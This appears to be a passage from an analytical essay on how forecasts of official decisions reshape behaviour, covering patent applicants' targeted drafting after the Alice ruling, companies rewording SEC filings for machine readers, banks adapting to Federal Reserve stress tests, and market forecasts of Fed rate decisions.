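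Real forecasts are far from perfect, as the 61% accuracy for US lawsuits shows. Lera and colleagues also found that richer information improved forecasts mainly for cases that were already fairly clear, and barely helped with the hardest ones. Even if everyone had forecasts, the hardest disputes might therefore stay in court. Forecasting could also favour companies that sue often, because they can spread the cost of a tool over thousands of routine claims, while the people they sue have no tool and no lawyer.

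In a talk at the University of Hong Kong, *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Algorithm*, Niblett (2025) presented empirical work on how settlements change when the parties can see an algorithm's prediction as they negotiate. Stiglitz cites a later draft, written with Benjamin Chen, as evidence linking predictions to the beliefs that lead people to settle. Niblett co-founded Blue J, a company that sells AI tools to tax and legal professionals.

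The trial has already influenced Mexican law. Sadka showed early results to a group helping to draft the country's 2019 labour reform, which now requires most workers and employers to attempt conciliation before a lawsuit. On the CSAE podcast, Sadka said that digital records from the new conciliation centres and courts could make future calculators more accurate. But if the centres gave every worker a forecast, those records would no longer show how disputes end without one.

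## Patent applications and company reports written for their predicted readers

In Mexico City, workers and employers saw forecasts after their disputes had begun, and the forecasts changed which cases went to a judge. A patent applicant can consult a forecast earlier, while still writing the application. Rewording it can then change both which official reads the application and what that official decides.

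### How an application reaches its examiner

A US patent application describes an invention and sets out claims, which define what the patent would cover. Contractors for the US Patent and Trademark Office (the Patent Office) classify each application by subject. The Patent Office uses the classification to send the application to one of hundreds of art units, groups of examiners who handle the same kind of technology. Related art units form a technology centre. An examiner in the unit replies with an office action, which either allows the claims or rejects them and gives reasons. The applicant can argue against a rejection or amend the claims, so an application may receive several rejections before the Patent Office allows it or the applicant gives up.

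Some examining units allow a far larger share of applications than others. IPWatchdog's *Business Methods by the Numbers* (2012) gives counts for ten units that handled class 705, which covers data processing for finance and business. Unit 3621 had allowed 449 applications and applicants had abandoned 625, a success rate of 42%. In unit 3689 the figures were 18 and 415, or 4%. Examiners within a unit can differ almost as much. IPWatchdog's *Avoiding Alice Rejections with Predictive Analytics* compares two experienced examiners in unit 3622 who had handled about the same number of applications, one of whom had allowed 31% and the other 6.5%.

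These rates alone do not show how much moving to another unit would improve an application's chances. Suppose one unit allows 10% of applications and another allows 70%. The first unit may have stricter examiners, in which case moving to the second would help a great deal, or it may receive weaker inventions, in which case the same application may fail in either unit. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and a tool that reports only each unit's allowance rate cannot separate them.

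### What the *Alice* ruling changed

In June 2014 the Supreme Court held in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* that patent claims on an electronic escrow service covered an abstract idea, and that carrying out the idea on a computer did not make it patentable. Examiners then had to ask whether a claim involved an abstract idea and, if so, whether it added an inventive concept. A claim that fails this test receives an eligibility rejection, even if the invention is new and not obvious.

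The effect was concentrated in the business-method units, which handle electronic commerce and finance. Patent Progress found that they accounted for nearly all of the increase in eligibility rejections. Patentology's *New USPTO Data Set Reveals Recent Trends in Software and Business Method* (2017) shows that patents from these units fell by about 75% and had not recovered by February 2017. Patents from software units kept pace with those in other fields. According to IPWatchdog's *Is there a Tide-Change in the Prospects of Patenting Business Method Innovations?* (2017), only 3.5% of office actions in the business-method units in early 2016 were allowances. The share of applications that eventually succeeded was higher, because one application can receive several office actions.

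A company with a new online payment system therefore had a strong reason to care how its patent application was classified. The next letter from the Office would almost certainly be a rejection if the application went to a finance unit, but the odds were much better if the system looked like network software.

### Predicting the art unit from a draft

Targeted drafting is patent lawyers' term for writing an application so that it goes to a favourable unit. Crouch's *An Old Trick in the Patent Book* (2026) traces the practice to Alexander Graham Bell, who titled his 1876 telephone application "Improvement in Telegraphy". The examiner did not realise that the application covered the transmission of speech, and so did not search for earlier work on it. The US government later challenged the patent, alleging that Bell had deliberately kept the wording vague, but the patent survived.

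Software companies now sell tools that predict a draft application's art unit and suggest different wording. One provider, writing on IPWatchdog, had data on more than six million applications. Nearly half of those with an *Alice* rejection were in class 705, and the provider concluded that an application's class predicted such rejections better than its art unit did. It claimed that it could identify the words that steered an application towards a class, such as "loan" and "auction", and that changing them would alter the odds.

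The provider published no figure for how often its predictions were right, and the claim about changing words goes beyond the evidence it gave. Applications that mention auctions tend to be about auctions, so if a lawyer deletes the word but the claims still describe people bidding for goods, the contractor may well choose the same class. To show that the wording itself matters, the provider would need to compare versions of an application that differ only in those words.

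Applicants may also rely on a prediction of the wrong outcome. Of the two examiners in unit 3622, one allowed 31% of applications and issued *Alice* rejections on 34 of them, while the other allowed 6.5% and issued *Alice* rejections on 13. An applicant who tried only to avoid an *Alice* rejection would prefer the second examiner and would probably not get a patent.

Practitioners give similar advice without using software. IPWatchdog's *Changes in Patent Language to Ensure Eligibility Under Alice* (2017) suggests stressing technical aspects in the title, the abstract and the first independent claim. IPWatchdog's *Avoid the Patent Pit of Despair* (2020) warns that the choice of art unit can almost decide whether a patent is ever granted.

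Some newer tools simulate the examiner as well. *QuantumNovelty* (2026) describes an AI system for quantum computing patents in which six simulated specialists criticise an application. Its drafting mode uses that analysis to help write one. But a simulated examiner is useful only if it raises the objections a real one would. In *The Patent Lottery* (2026), 14 simulated examiners reviewed 100 applications that had gone to the Patent Office's appeal board. Eligibility was at issue in 29 of them, and the simulated examiners raised it in one. An applicant who revised a draft until this panel stopped objecting would have learned almost nothing about the risk from *Alice*. The paper advises against using the system in fields where eligibility is the main issue, and proposes a separate stage for it.

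### Evidence that applicants act on their expectations

The clearest evidence concerns individual examiners and predates both *Alice* and the commercial tools. Applicants send the Patent Office lists of earlier patents relevant to their invention, some when they file and others later. These citations influence which examiner gets the application, so a company that cites a patent reviewed by a tough examiner may be more likely to get that examiner.

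In *Can firms avoid tough patent examiners through examiner‐shopping?*, Barber and Diestre (2022) compared the citations that companies submitted at the start of 9,763 patent applications from 2000 to 2006 with those they submitted after the patent office had chosen an examiner. Companies were more likely to cite patents reviewed by lenient examiners at the start, and to hold back those reviewed by tough examiners until later. The companies that did this were developing strategically important technology in fields crowded with other firms' patents, and they faced little risk of litigation. Companies at greater risk would have less to gain from lenient examiners, who tend to grant weaker patents that courts are more likely to invalidate.

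Companies often discover relevant patents late, but that wouldn't explain why the late citations tended to be ones that lead to tough examiners. The study is observational, so some other difference between the cited patents could be responsible. For example, tough examiners may work in fields where earlier patents are harder to find. If Barber and Diestre are right, the companies were acting on a forecast of how an official would behave, probably based on their lawyers' own judgment rather than a model's output.

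After *Alice*, applicants had a reason to avoid whole units. Patentology found that the business-method units' share of all filings was steady or rising slightly until June 2014 and then fell. By the end of 2016 it was barely half its level in early 2015. The software units' share rose over the same period. IPWatchdog reports that filings in class 705 were more than 25% below their level before the ruling.

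Both sets of figures are uncertain for the last year or two because the Office had not yet published or assigned many recent applications. Comparing the business-method units with all filings corrects for this only if those units' applications take no longer than others to appear in the data.

Kesan and Wang (2020), in *Eligible Subject Matter at the Patent Office*, found less sign of a shift. Among applications that had received an office action by the end of 2016, monthly business-method filings fell by 38% in the year after *Alice*. But applicants waited 18 months on average for a first action, so this sample left out many later filings. In a fuller set of records, business methods made up 12.4% of all filings both before the ruling and in 2016.

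One reason for the difference is that Kesan and Wang counted everything in Technology Center 3600 as a business method, although the centre also handles subjects such as animal husbandry. Patentology's narrower group made up 769 of 28,138 applications in January 2012, or less than 3%. If that group shrank by a quarter, the centre's share of applications would fall by only about 0.7 percentage points, which growth in its other fields could offset. A fall of a half would be harder to offset, so the true decline was probably closer to a quarter.

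### Did the inventions change?

Applicants could have described the same inventions in more technical terms, decided not to seek patents on weak ones, or begun to invent different things. The last explanation is less likely for the early decline, which began within weeks of the ruling, because companies file applications on work they have already done. Lawyers can change a draft, or advise against filing, much faster than a company can change its research. By 2016, research could have changed too.

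Mark Summerfield, writing in Patentology, suspected that applicants were both filing fewer business-method applications and disguising them in "technical garb". Summerfield reasoned that if many disguised applications were reaching the software units, rejections there should rise.

In Kesan and Wang's data on software applications examined after *Alice*, 9.7% of final decisions included an eligibility rejection if the applicant had filed before the ruling, and 9.8% if the applicant had filed after it. This rough comparison seems to rule out a large influx from the business-method units. But the software centres received about 7,900 applications a month, and those units can have lost at most a few hundred, so the change could be too small to show in the average.

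Two smaller groups of units fit Summerfield's prediction better. In computer networks, eligibility rejections made up 18% of office actions on applications filed before *Alice* and 26.5% on those filed after. In cryptography and security, the share rose from 18% to 24%. A payment system described in technical terms might well go to one of these groups. However, examiners also reviewed the applications filed after *Alice* at a later date, and may have become stricter by then.

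Other would-be applicants didn't file. A commenter on IPWatchdog recalled that lawyers had told clients with inventions like the one in *Alice* "to not even bother". This selection effect would raise the allowance rate even if nobody wrote a better application, just as dropping weak drugs would raise the drug approval rate.

Selection also makes it hard to tell how well redrafting worked. For business methods in the broad sense, eligibility rejections appeared in 45% of final decisions on applications filed before *Alice* and 14% on those filed afterwards. Kesan and Wang take this as evidence that applicants had learned to write applications that met the new test. But the rate would also be lower if the weakest inventions were missing from the later group, and few applications in that group had reached a final decision by the time the data ended. Kesan and Wang think applicants in finance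 and electronic commerce, the fields closest to *Alice*, had not adjusted successfully, so the improvement may have come largely from other fields in the same technology centre.

None of these figures shows that prediction tools caused the shift, because any patent lawyer who had read about *Alice* knew to avoid the finance units. Isolating the tools' effect would take a trial like the one in Mexico City.

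### How the Patent Office responded

The Patent Office has changed how it treats applications several times since *Alice*, and each change can make a forecast outdated. In the business-method units, allowances rose from 3.5% of office actions in early 2016 to 8.2% in early 2017. IPWatchdog gives three possible reasons: better drafting, new court decisions that gave applicants more arguments, and a new director for most of the units. All three came at about the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the figures how much each contributed.

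In *Adjusting to Alice*, Toole and Pairolero (2020), both economists at the Patent Office, tried to separate examiners' behaviour from applicants'. They compared 33 technology classes that had featured in court cases about abstract ideas with 382 that had not. They looked only at the first office action, before applicants could respond. They also included only applications filed before each rule change, so nobody could have written them with the new rules in mind.

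| Event | Chance of an eligibility rejection in the first office action | Variance between examiners' rejection rates |
|---|---|---|
| *Alice* ruling, June 2014 | Up 31% by December 2015 | Up 26% by December 2015 |
| Memo to examiners, April 2018 | Down 1.6 percentage points | No clear change |
| New guidance, January 2019 | Down 25% by January 2020 | Down 44% within a year |

The 2019 guidance told examiners to accept a claim that included an abstract idea if the claim put the idea to a practical use. A model trained on decisions from 2018 would therefore have predicted too many rejections in 2019, even for applications whose text had not changed. This is drift from outside, because the Office was trying to make decisions under *Alice* more consistent and there is no sign that it was reacting to prediction tools. The guidance may still have made the tools less valuable, since applicants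 gain less from predicting their examiner if all examiners decide alike.

The Office has also changed how it assigns applications to examiners. In October 2020 it replaced the old US classification, including class 705, with the more detailed Cooperative Patent Classification. Managing IP's *USPTO patent boss lays out big changes to exam times and routing* reports a talk in which Drew Hirshfeld, then the commissioner for patents, explained the new system. The Office builds a technological profile of each examiner from the cases that person has handled, and matches it to all the classifications on each new application. If several examiners are equally suitable, the Office chooses between them by workload.

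Avoiding a single class is probably less useful under this system, because the match depends on everything the classifiers identified in the application. But the classifications still come from the applicant's text, and a company with enough data can learn the new pattern. In February 2026, Crouch described targeted drafting as a current practice, so the new system has not ended it.

In a pilot programme that began in October 2025, the Office uses an AI tool to search for earlier patents and published applications before an examiner starts work. The search is based on the new application's text and classifications. The Office then sends the applicant a ranked list of up to ten documents. The applicant need not reply, but can amend the claims, postpone the examination or abandon the application.

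The search's list of documents can work as a warning to the applicant, though it does not predict a decision. If the applicant narrows a claim to avoid an earlier patent on the list, the examiner no longer has to reject the claim because of that patent. Judging the search by how many of its documents later appear in rejections would therefore undervalue it.

Few applicants have taken part. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* reports that by April 16, 2026 the Office had received 169 petitions and granted 76, although the programme had 3,200 places. The Office had already dropped the $450 fee and extended the deadline to June. One lawyer complained that three of the ten documents on a list were barely relevant and the other seven "missed the mark by miles". That is one person's experience, and low participation makes the programme hard to evaluate. The Office would learn more by sending the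 lists to a random group of applicants.

### Company reports and a list of negative words

Company reports offer clearer evidence that companies adapt their writing to software that reads it, because researchers know when one widely used rule for scoring the language became public. US public companies must file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them on its EDGAR website. Investors use programs to download and score the reports, then trade on the results.

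Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening?*, used the website's records to estimate how many machine readers each company could expect. If one internet address downloaded reports from more than 50 companies in a day, they counted its downloads that day as automatic. They also counted downloads by web crawlers identified in the records. For each new report, they averaged the automatic downloads that the company's reports from roughly the previous year had received in their first week. Because the measure uses earlier reports, the wording of the new one cannot affect it.

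Automatic downloads grew from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, when they made up 78% of the total. Companies whose reports were downloaded automatically more often had reports that were easier for a program to process, for example with clearly marked tables. The number of ordinary downloads had no such association.

The natural experiment came from a 2011 paper by Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald that included a list of words that are negative in financial documents. Researchers had previously relied on a general psychological dictionary from Harvard, but the new list soon became a standard tool for programs that score company reports. If companies were writing for these programs, companies whose reports had many machine readers should have begun to avoid the listed words after 2011. They would have had no such reason to avoid words that were negative only in the Harvard dictionary.

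Cao and colleagues found this pattern when they compared the third of companies whose reports had the most automatic downloads to the third whose reports had the fewest. Up to 2010, the gap between the two measures of negative language followed the same trend in both groups. After 2011, the companies with the most automatic downloads cut their use of the newly listed words, relative to both the Harvard words and the other group. They also used fewer words from Loughran and McDonald's lists for uncertainty and litigation.

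The Harvard dictionary helps rule out the possibility that the heavily downloaded companies simply had better news to report after 2011, because better news should have reduced their use of both kinds of negative words. The companies were not randomly assigned to have machine readers, so something else that affected them after 2011 could still have contributed, but it would have to have changed their use of the listed words in particular.

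These readers were mainly investors. Five of the ten heaviest downloaders were quantitative hedge funds, including Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma, and most of the others were brokers and investment banks. The study therefore shows companies adapting their filings to a known scoring rule, not to a forecast of a regulator's decision. The reports are regulatory documents, but the companies were trying to influence investors' opinions of them, and the study does not examine whether the SEC treated the companies differently.

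A company that wants to score better on a word-counting program can consult a published list of the words it counts. Patent applicants have to infer which words matter or pay for tools that are sold as identifying them. Applicants should therefore find it harder to adapt, unless the tools work as well as their sellers claim.

### What redrafting does to an older model

Suppose a model learned from 200 patent applications, half of which mentioned auctions. Examiners allowed 10 of the 100 that mentioned auctions and 60 of the 100 that did not. The model predicts rejection for any application that mentions auctions and allowance for the rest, so it correctly predicts 90 outcomes in the first group and 60 in the second, an accuracy of 75%.

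Applications for 200 similar inventions arrive the next year, but 50 of the applicants with auction systems remove the word. The model now predicts that examiners will allow these 50. The effect on its accuracy depends on what else the applicants changed.

| What the 50 applicants do | How many of the 50 succeed | Model's accuracy on all 200 | Accuracy of always predicting the commonest outcome |
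|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the word | 5 | 75% | 65% |
| Remove the word, but examiners decide as before | 5 | 55% | 65% |
| Remove the word and reach a more lenient unit | 35 | 70% | 50% |
| Remove the word and add a real technical solution | 35 | 70% | 50% |

If the new wording doesn't change examiners' decisions, the model becomes less accurate than always predicting rejection. It had learned that the word was associated with rejection, although examiners weren't rejecting applications because of it. Retraining on the new applications would remove this error until applicants changed their wording again.

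If the rewording succeeds, the model loses much less accuracy, because its predictions of allowance are now often right. The last two rows of the table are identical, although applicants found an easier examiner in one and wrote better applications in the other. We therefore cannot tell gaming from improvement using the model's accuracy or the allowance rate.

A better way to distinguish them is to ask whether a careful examiner who knew all the facts would have a new reason to allow the application. A company that narrows a claim after seeing an earlier patent gives the examiner such a reason because it is asking for less, but one that delays citing a patent to avoid a tough examiner changes neither the invention nor the claims. Similarly, clearly marked tables in a company report help any program that reads them, while replacing a word on a scoring list with a milder one that isn't on it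 only improves the score.

Many changes to patent applications are harder to judge. Mark Nowotarski, who specialises in business-method patents, described asking a client's software developers why they had built a financial system the way they did. He then based the application on their technical answer and avoided financial terms. The questioning produces information that the application would otherwise lack, and basing the claims on it may narrow them. Avoiding financial terms mainly affects which part of the patent office examines the application. When an applicant does both and succeeds, either change may be the reason.

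Readers of the provider's article on IPWatchdog also disagreed about whether steering an application elsewhere was unfair. One asked why lawyers would "sneak" patents past the Office if courts would later refuse to enforce them. Others replied that some units rejected inventions that deserved protection, and that avoiding those units was legitimate. If they are right about the units, gaming can lead to the correct decision. But the same wording would help an applicant whose invention was not eligible, and the unit that received the application might not notice.

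Courts can later re-examine a patent and need not agree with the Office. Fenwick's *AliceStorm at the USPTO*, written two years after the ruling, reports that federal courts had invalidated about 77% of the business-method patents and 64% of the software patents challenged under *Alice*. A business method that was accepted as software might therefore win a patent and lose it in court. If applicants who redrafted had mostly improved their applications, their patents should survive such challenges more often than similar older ones. But few patents ever reach a court, and owners who doubt that theirs would survive have good reason not to sue.

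## Bank supervision: tests that banks model and forecasts that supervisors watch

Large US banks have something more regular to predict than patent applicants, who must guess how an examiner will react to a draft. Each year the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, uses models to estimate how large banks would fare in a severe recession. The result of this stress test determines part of the capital each bank must have. Capital is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. A higher requirement leaves a bank less to pay out in dividends or forces it to lend less, so banks have strong reasons to forecast the Fed's result and arrange their business around it. The Fed, in turn, watches market forecasts, including forecasts of its own decisions.

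### How the test sets a bank's capital

The Fed begins its stress test by writing a scenario. The 2026 scenario was a recession in which unemployment peaked at 10%, house prices fell by about 30% and commercial property prices fell by 39%, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). The Fed then feeds the scenario and detailed data from each bank into 21 models, which it lists in a proposal to change the test, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). Some models project losses on one type of loan, such as credit cards, while others project trading losses or income. Together they estimate the bank's capital over the next nine quarters, assuming the bank does not shrink to protect itself.

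Supervisors measure capital as a percentage of the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The bank's stress capital buffer is the fall in this ratio from its starting point to its lowest point in the scenario, plus a year of planned dividends, with a floor of 2.5%. Suppose a bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, its ratio falls from 12% to 9%, and it plans dividends worth 0.5% of those assets. Its buffer is then 3.5%, or $35 billion, on top of a basic minimum of 4.5%.

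Before 2020, the Fed used the test mainly to decide whether to block a bank's plans for paying its shareholders. It now uses the result to calculate the bank's capital requirement, so each tenth of a percentage point in the projected fall changes this bank's required capital by $1 billion.

### Last year's result as a forecast

The simplest forecast of a bank's stress test result is its result from the year before. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2015) compares the losses that the Fed projected in consecutive years, by bank and type of loan, for the 18 banks that took part in every test from 2012 to 2014. A correlation of 1 would mean that a linear rule could predict one year's projected losses exactly from the previous year's.

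| What the correlation compares | 2012 and 2013 | 2013 and 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses in dollars, main types of loan | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Loss rates, all types of loan, without one outlier | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Loss rates, credit cards | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Loss rates, second mortgages | 0.10 | 0.41 |

The dollar figures partly reflect size, since a bank with ten times as many mortgages will usually lose more on them every year. Loss rates, which divide the loss by the amount lent, remove this effect. Loss rates were less predictable, but the correlation rose for every type of loan between the first pair of years and the second. Glasserman and Tangirala also tried to forecast loss rates from share prices and banks' actual loan losses, but adding these to the previous year's rate improved the forecasts little.

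The test also seemed less informative than its complexity implied. In 2014 the Fed published results for two hypothetical recessions, one more severe than the other. A bank's projected losses in the milder recession predicted its losses in the severe one almost perfectly, even though each recession was defined by 28 economic variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers, and one could have been relatively hard on credit cards and the other on mortgages. Bank of America's projected losses, for example, were a little over 25% higher in the severe recession across all seven types of loan.

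The day after the 2014 results, the correlation between banks' loss rates and their share returns, after adjusting for market movements, was only 0.12. Glasserman and Tangirala took this as a sign that investors learned little from the results. But with 17 banks, a correlation would have to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a real reaction. The Federal Reserve's proposal cites several other studies in which test results did affect share prices.

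A bank whose loans hardly change should get much the same result each year, so a predictable result is not necessarily a fault. Glasserman and Tangirala worried that the test would become routine while real crises remained unpredictable. Banks would then learn to pass one familiar test, and might take on new risks that it did not detect. Glasserman and Tangirala suggested using more scenarios and varying them in kind as well as in severity.

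### How banks have adapted

In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, Barr (2025), a Fed governor who became vice chair for supervision in 2022, said that some banks bought "macro hedges" in the late 2010s. These contracts would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But they were short-term and would have been prohibitively expensive to renew as a real recession approached. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice. Barr did not name the banks or give a total, so outsiders cannot judge how common it was.

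Banks can also make their accounts look better for the date on which the Fed takes its data. Marcia Cornett and colleagues, in *An Examination of Bank Behavior around Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (2020), found that tested banks improved their capital ratios more than untested banks did in the quarter when a test began, and then reversed course. In 2019, Falk Bräuning and José Fillat of the Boston Fed found a slower change, in which banks that had done badly in a test tended to make their loan portfolios more like those of banks that had done well. Banks can adapt to a test in this way without access to its equations, although they might also copy successful rivals for ordinary commercial reasons.

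European banks run the European Banking Authority's stress test on their own models, so they can also change the models. Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, used the published figures to estimate what each bank's 2014 models would have projected under the 2016 scenario. Suppose a bank's 2014 figures imply that it loses 1% of its mortgage lending for every 10% fall in house prices. If prices fall by 20% in the 2016 scenario, the 2014 models would project a loss of 2%. If the bank projects only 1.5%, and its mortgages are no safer than before, the difference comes from a change in its model.

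The banks whose projected losses would have risen most under their old models made the model changes that reduced losses most. In VoxEU's *How EU banks modelled their stress away*, Niepmann and Stebunovs conclude that some banks had manipulated the results. Some of the pattern could be a statistical artefact. If the estimate of a bank's old model is too pessimistic by chance, the bank will appear to have avoided a large increase in losses by changing the model. Real improvements in the models could also lower projected losses, though there is no obvious reason for the reductions to be largest at the banks most exposed to the new scenario.

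### The argument over secret models

The Fed prevents this kind of manipulation by using its own models. Until 2025 it published each year's scenario and a description of the models, but not their full equations. Barr compares full disclosure to handing out the questions before an exam.

Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 8% in a real recession, but the Fed's model projects 8% for one and 4% for the other. A bank that knows this can move $50 billion from the first kind to the second, which cuts its projected losses by $2 billion without making it any safer. If every bank knows the model, they may all move into the same loans, and a single mistake in it could weaken the whole banking system. Banks may also stop investing in their own ways of measuring risk. Critics of disclosure call this reliance on one model a "model monoculture".

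Secrecy still has a purpose despite the predictability that Glasserman and Tangirala found. A bank that keeps last year's loans can expect roughly last year's result. But to exploit the test, it has to know how the result would change if it held different loans, and past results are a much poorer guide to that.

Barr also fears that public comment would weaken the test over time. Banks have reason to object only when a model overstates their losses, so each round of comments would push requirements down. Public comment would also slow the Fed's response to new risks. Barr's example is the supervisory stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed mortgage companies. That test became formulaic and missed the risks building up before the 2008 financial crisis.

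The banks argue first that the test denies them due process, because it imposes a binding requirement worth billions of dollars through a calculation they are not allowed to see and so cannot properly contest. Trade groups sued the Fed over this in December 2024. Michelle Bowman, who now leads the Fed's bank supervision, largely agreed. ABA Banking Journal (2025) quotes her complaint that the programme had always lacked "any meaningful appeals process". There was a process, and Goldman Sachs used it in 2024 to get its buffer reduced from 6.4% to 6.2%, but a bank that can't see the equations will find it hard to prove an error in them. Secrecy also prevents outside experts from finding honest mistakes in the models. If a model exaggerates the risk of small-business loans, for example, banks will make fewer of them or charge more.

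Banks object to volatility too. The Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest US banks, argues that results from such models are inherently volatile and that different reasonable assumptions can produce very different results. This can be true even with correlations of 0.96 and 0.99. If a harsher scenario raises every bank's losses by a fifth, the correlation between the two years does not fall.

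A small percentage change in losses can also cause a larger percentage change in the buffer, because income offsets much of the loss. If the bank in the earlier example loses $70 billion in the scenario and earns $40 billion, its capital falls by $30 billion, or 3% of its risk-weighted assets. If its losses rise by 10%, to $77 billion, its capital falls by $37 billion and its buffer rises by a fifth, from 3.5% to 4.2%.

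Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of the changes, sees some uncertainty as the purpose of the test. "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide," Warren said in a statement quoted by Banking Dive. As a compromise, Barr proposed that the Fed keep its models secret but stop using the test to set capital requirements, and raise the fixed requirements to make up the difference. This would remove the legal case for publishing the models and much of the reward for gaming them, but banks with different risks would face more uniform requirements. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, replied that the proposal would abandon commitments the Fed had made to the public and to a court.

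### What the Fed decided

In October 2025 the Fed proposed to consult the public every year on its scenarios and on any important change to its models. It published the models' equations and coefficients with the proposal. Governor Barr objected in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that the Fed should have asked first whether to disclose them, since it could not undo the disclosure.

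The proposal included some defences against gaming. The Fed would test each bank's balance sheet as of September 30 instead of December 31, and publish the draft scenario only after that date. Banks could then no longer adjust their loans to that year's scenario, although they could still adjust them to the models, which change less from year to year. The data would also be three months older. For banks with large trading businesses, the Fed could test trading positions on any date in a full year instead of within a five-month window, making it harder for banks to reduce their risk just for the test date.

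The Federal Reserve listed gaming and model monoculture among the drawbacks of its proposal, but judged that the benefits were larger. Barr pointed out that the Fed had not tried to estimate how far gaming would lower capital. He also calculated that the new models for loan, trading and operational losses would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected a new income model to offset most of this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the income model would rely partly on the industry's own estimates, which gives banks a reason to make them optimistic. His concern is reasonable given the European results.

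In February 2026 the Fed froze banks' capital buffers until 2027, when it could calculate them with models that took public comments into account. The next stress test therefore had no effect on capital requirements. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, dissented, calling the freeze an example of the stagnation he had predicted. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reported that the banks' total capital fell by less in that test than in any other since the 2020 reform.

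The Fed adopted the changes on September 30, 2026 by six votes to one, according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. Barr again voted against. From 2028 the Fed will base each buffer on the average of a bank's last two results, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The Fed expects its changes to reduce the yearly volatility of requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. Averaging alone could do this, because if a bank's results vary independently around a steady level, a two-year average halves the typical change from one year to the next. In that case, the lower volatility would not be evidence in favour of publishing the models.

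Nobody yet knows how much gaming will result from the disclosure. Researchers could look for it in the loans that the published models treat most leniently. If Barr is right, tested banks should have increased their holdings of those loans faster after October 2025 than banks too small for the test did.

### When a rescue depends on the price

Supervisors also use other people's forecasts about banks. The price of a bank's bonds falls when investors expect trouble, which they may notice before a supervisor does. But the price also depends on how investors expect the supervisor to respond. Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Simpson Prescott analysed this problem in *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2010).

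Suppose a bank's bond promises to pay $100, and a rescue would guarantee bondholders at least $90. Investors know the bank's condition, but the supervisor does not.

| Bank's condition | Bond's value without a rescue | Bond's value with a rescue | Does the bank need a rescue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | $100 | $100 | No |
| Weak | $90 | $90 | No |
| Failing | $60 | $90 | Yes |

The supervisor decides to rescue a failing bank if the price of its bond falls to $60. Investors expect the rescue, so they pay $90. The supervisor sees the $90 price and does nothing, so the bond is worth only $60. A price of $60 would also be wrong, because it would prompt a rescue that made the bond worth $90, so no price is right. The $60 price is a self-defeating forecast, and investors who foresee its effect will not trade at that price.

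The supervisor could step in at $90 instead, but would then also spend public money on weak banks that did not need it. Because investors expect the supervisor to rescue the failing banks and not the weak ones, the price no longer distinguishes between the two.

Better inspections can solve the problem. If examiners have established that the bank is either sound or failing, a price of $90 can only mean that it is failing. Bond and colleagues show more generally that a supervisor learns more from prices when its own information is good, so a government that dismissed its bank examiners and relied on market prices would learn less from those prices.

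Another possible remedy is to let traders also buy and sell a contract that pays out if the supervisor intervenes. When the bond costs $90, a high contract price would suggest that the bank is failing, and a low price that it is only weak. But if the supervisor acts on the contract's price, traders could bid it up for a weak bank, cause a needless rescue and collect the payout.

Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford had described a similar problem with setting interest rates in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997). Some economists had suggested that a central bank should adjust its interest rate until private forecasters expected inflation to be on target. Suppose the target is 2%, and forecasters learn of something that will push inflation to 4% unless the bank raises its rate. If they expect the bank to raise it enough to meet the target, they forecast 2%. The bank sees this forecast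 and leaves the rate alone, so inflation reaches 4%.

A perfectly successful policy would also make the forecast always 2%, whatever the forecasters knew, so they would have little reason to spend money on research. Bernanke and Woodford concluded that private forecasts could be a useful input for a central bank but could not replace its own analysis of the economy.

### Forecasts of interest-rate decisions

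The Fed's rate-setting committee normally meets eight times a year, and traders bet on each decision in advance. The oldest large market for these bets is in federal funds futures, contracts whose value depends on the average of a short-term interest rate over a month. Suppose the rate is 4%, and the only question is whether the committee will cut it by a quarter of a point. If futures prices imply an expected rate of 3.8% after the meeting, the chance of a cut is 0.2 ÷ 0.25, or 80%. This is approximate because some traders buy the contracts as insurance and will pay more than the odds justify.

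Prediction markets such as Kalshi offer a contract on each possible decision, so their prices give the probabilities more directly. In *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (2026), Anthony Diercks, Jared Dean Katz and Jonathan Wright found that the outcome Kalshi's traders considered most likely on the day before a meeting had matched the Fed's decision every time. No forecaster of the Supreme Court has matched that record, but the Fed is easier to predict because its officials give speeches about the economy between meetings, and by the last day the decision is often obvious. Comparing the accuracy of prices from six weeks earlier with that of a simple rule, such as always predicting "no change", would better test the traders' skill.

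Forecasts of a Fed decision are sometimes uncertain even on the last day. Before the September 2024 meeting, futures prices implied that a half-point cut was only somewhat more likely than a quarter-point cut. The Fed cut by half a point, but a trader who had been sure of that outcome would have been overconfident.

Market forecasts of the Fed's decisions could be accurate because traders understand the economy, because the Fed tells them its plans, or because the Fed avoids disappointing them. June 2022 fits the second explanation best. Officials had signalled a half-point rise, and then inflation data came out worse than expected. Two days before the decision, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the Fed was likely to consider three-quarters of a point. Market forecasts shifted within hours, and the Fed raised its rate by that amount. A score based on the final day's forecasts would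 be high, although traders had expected a different decision the week before.

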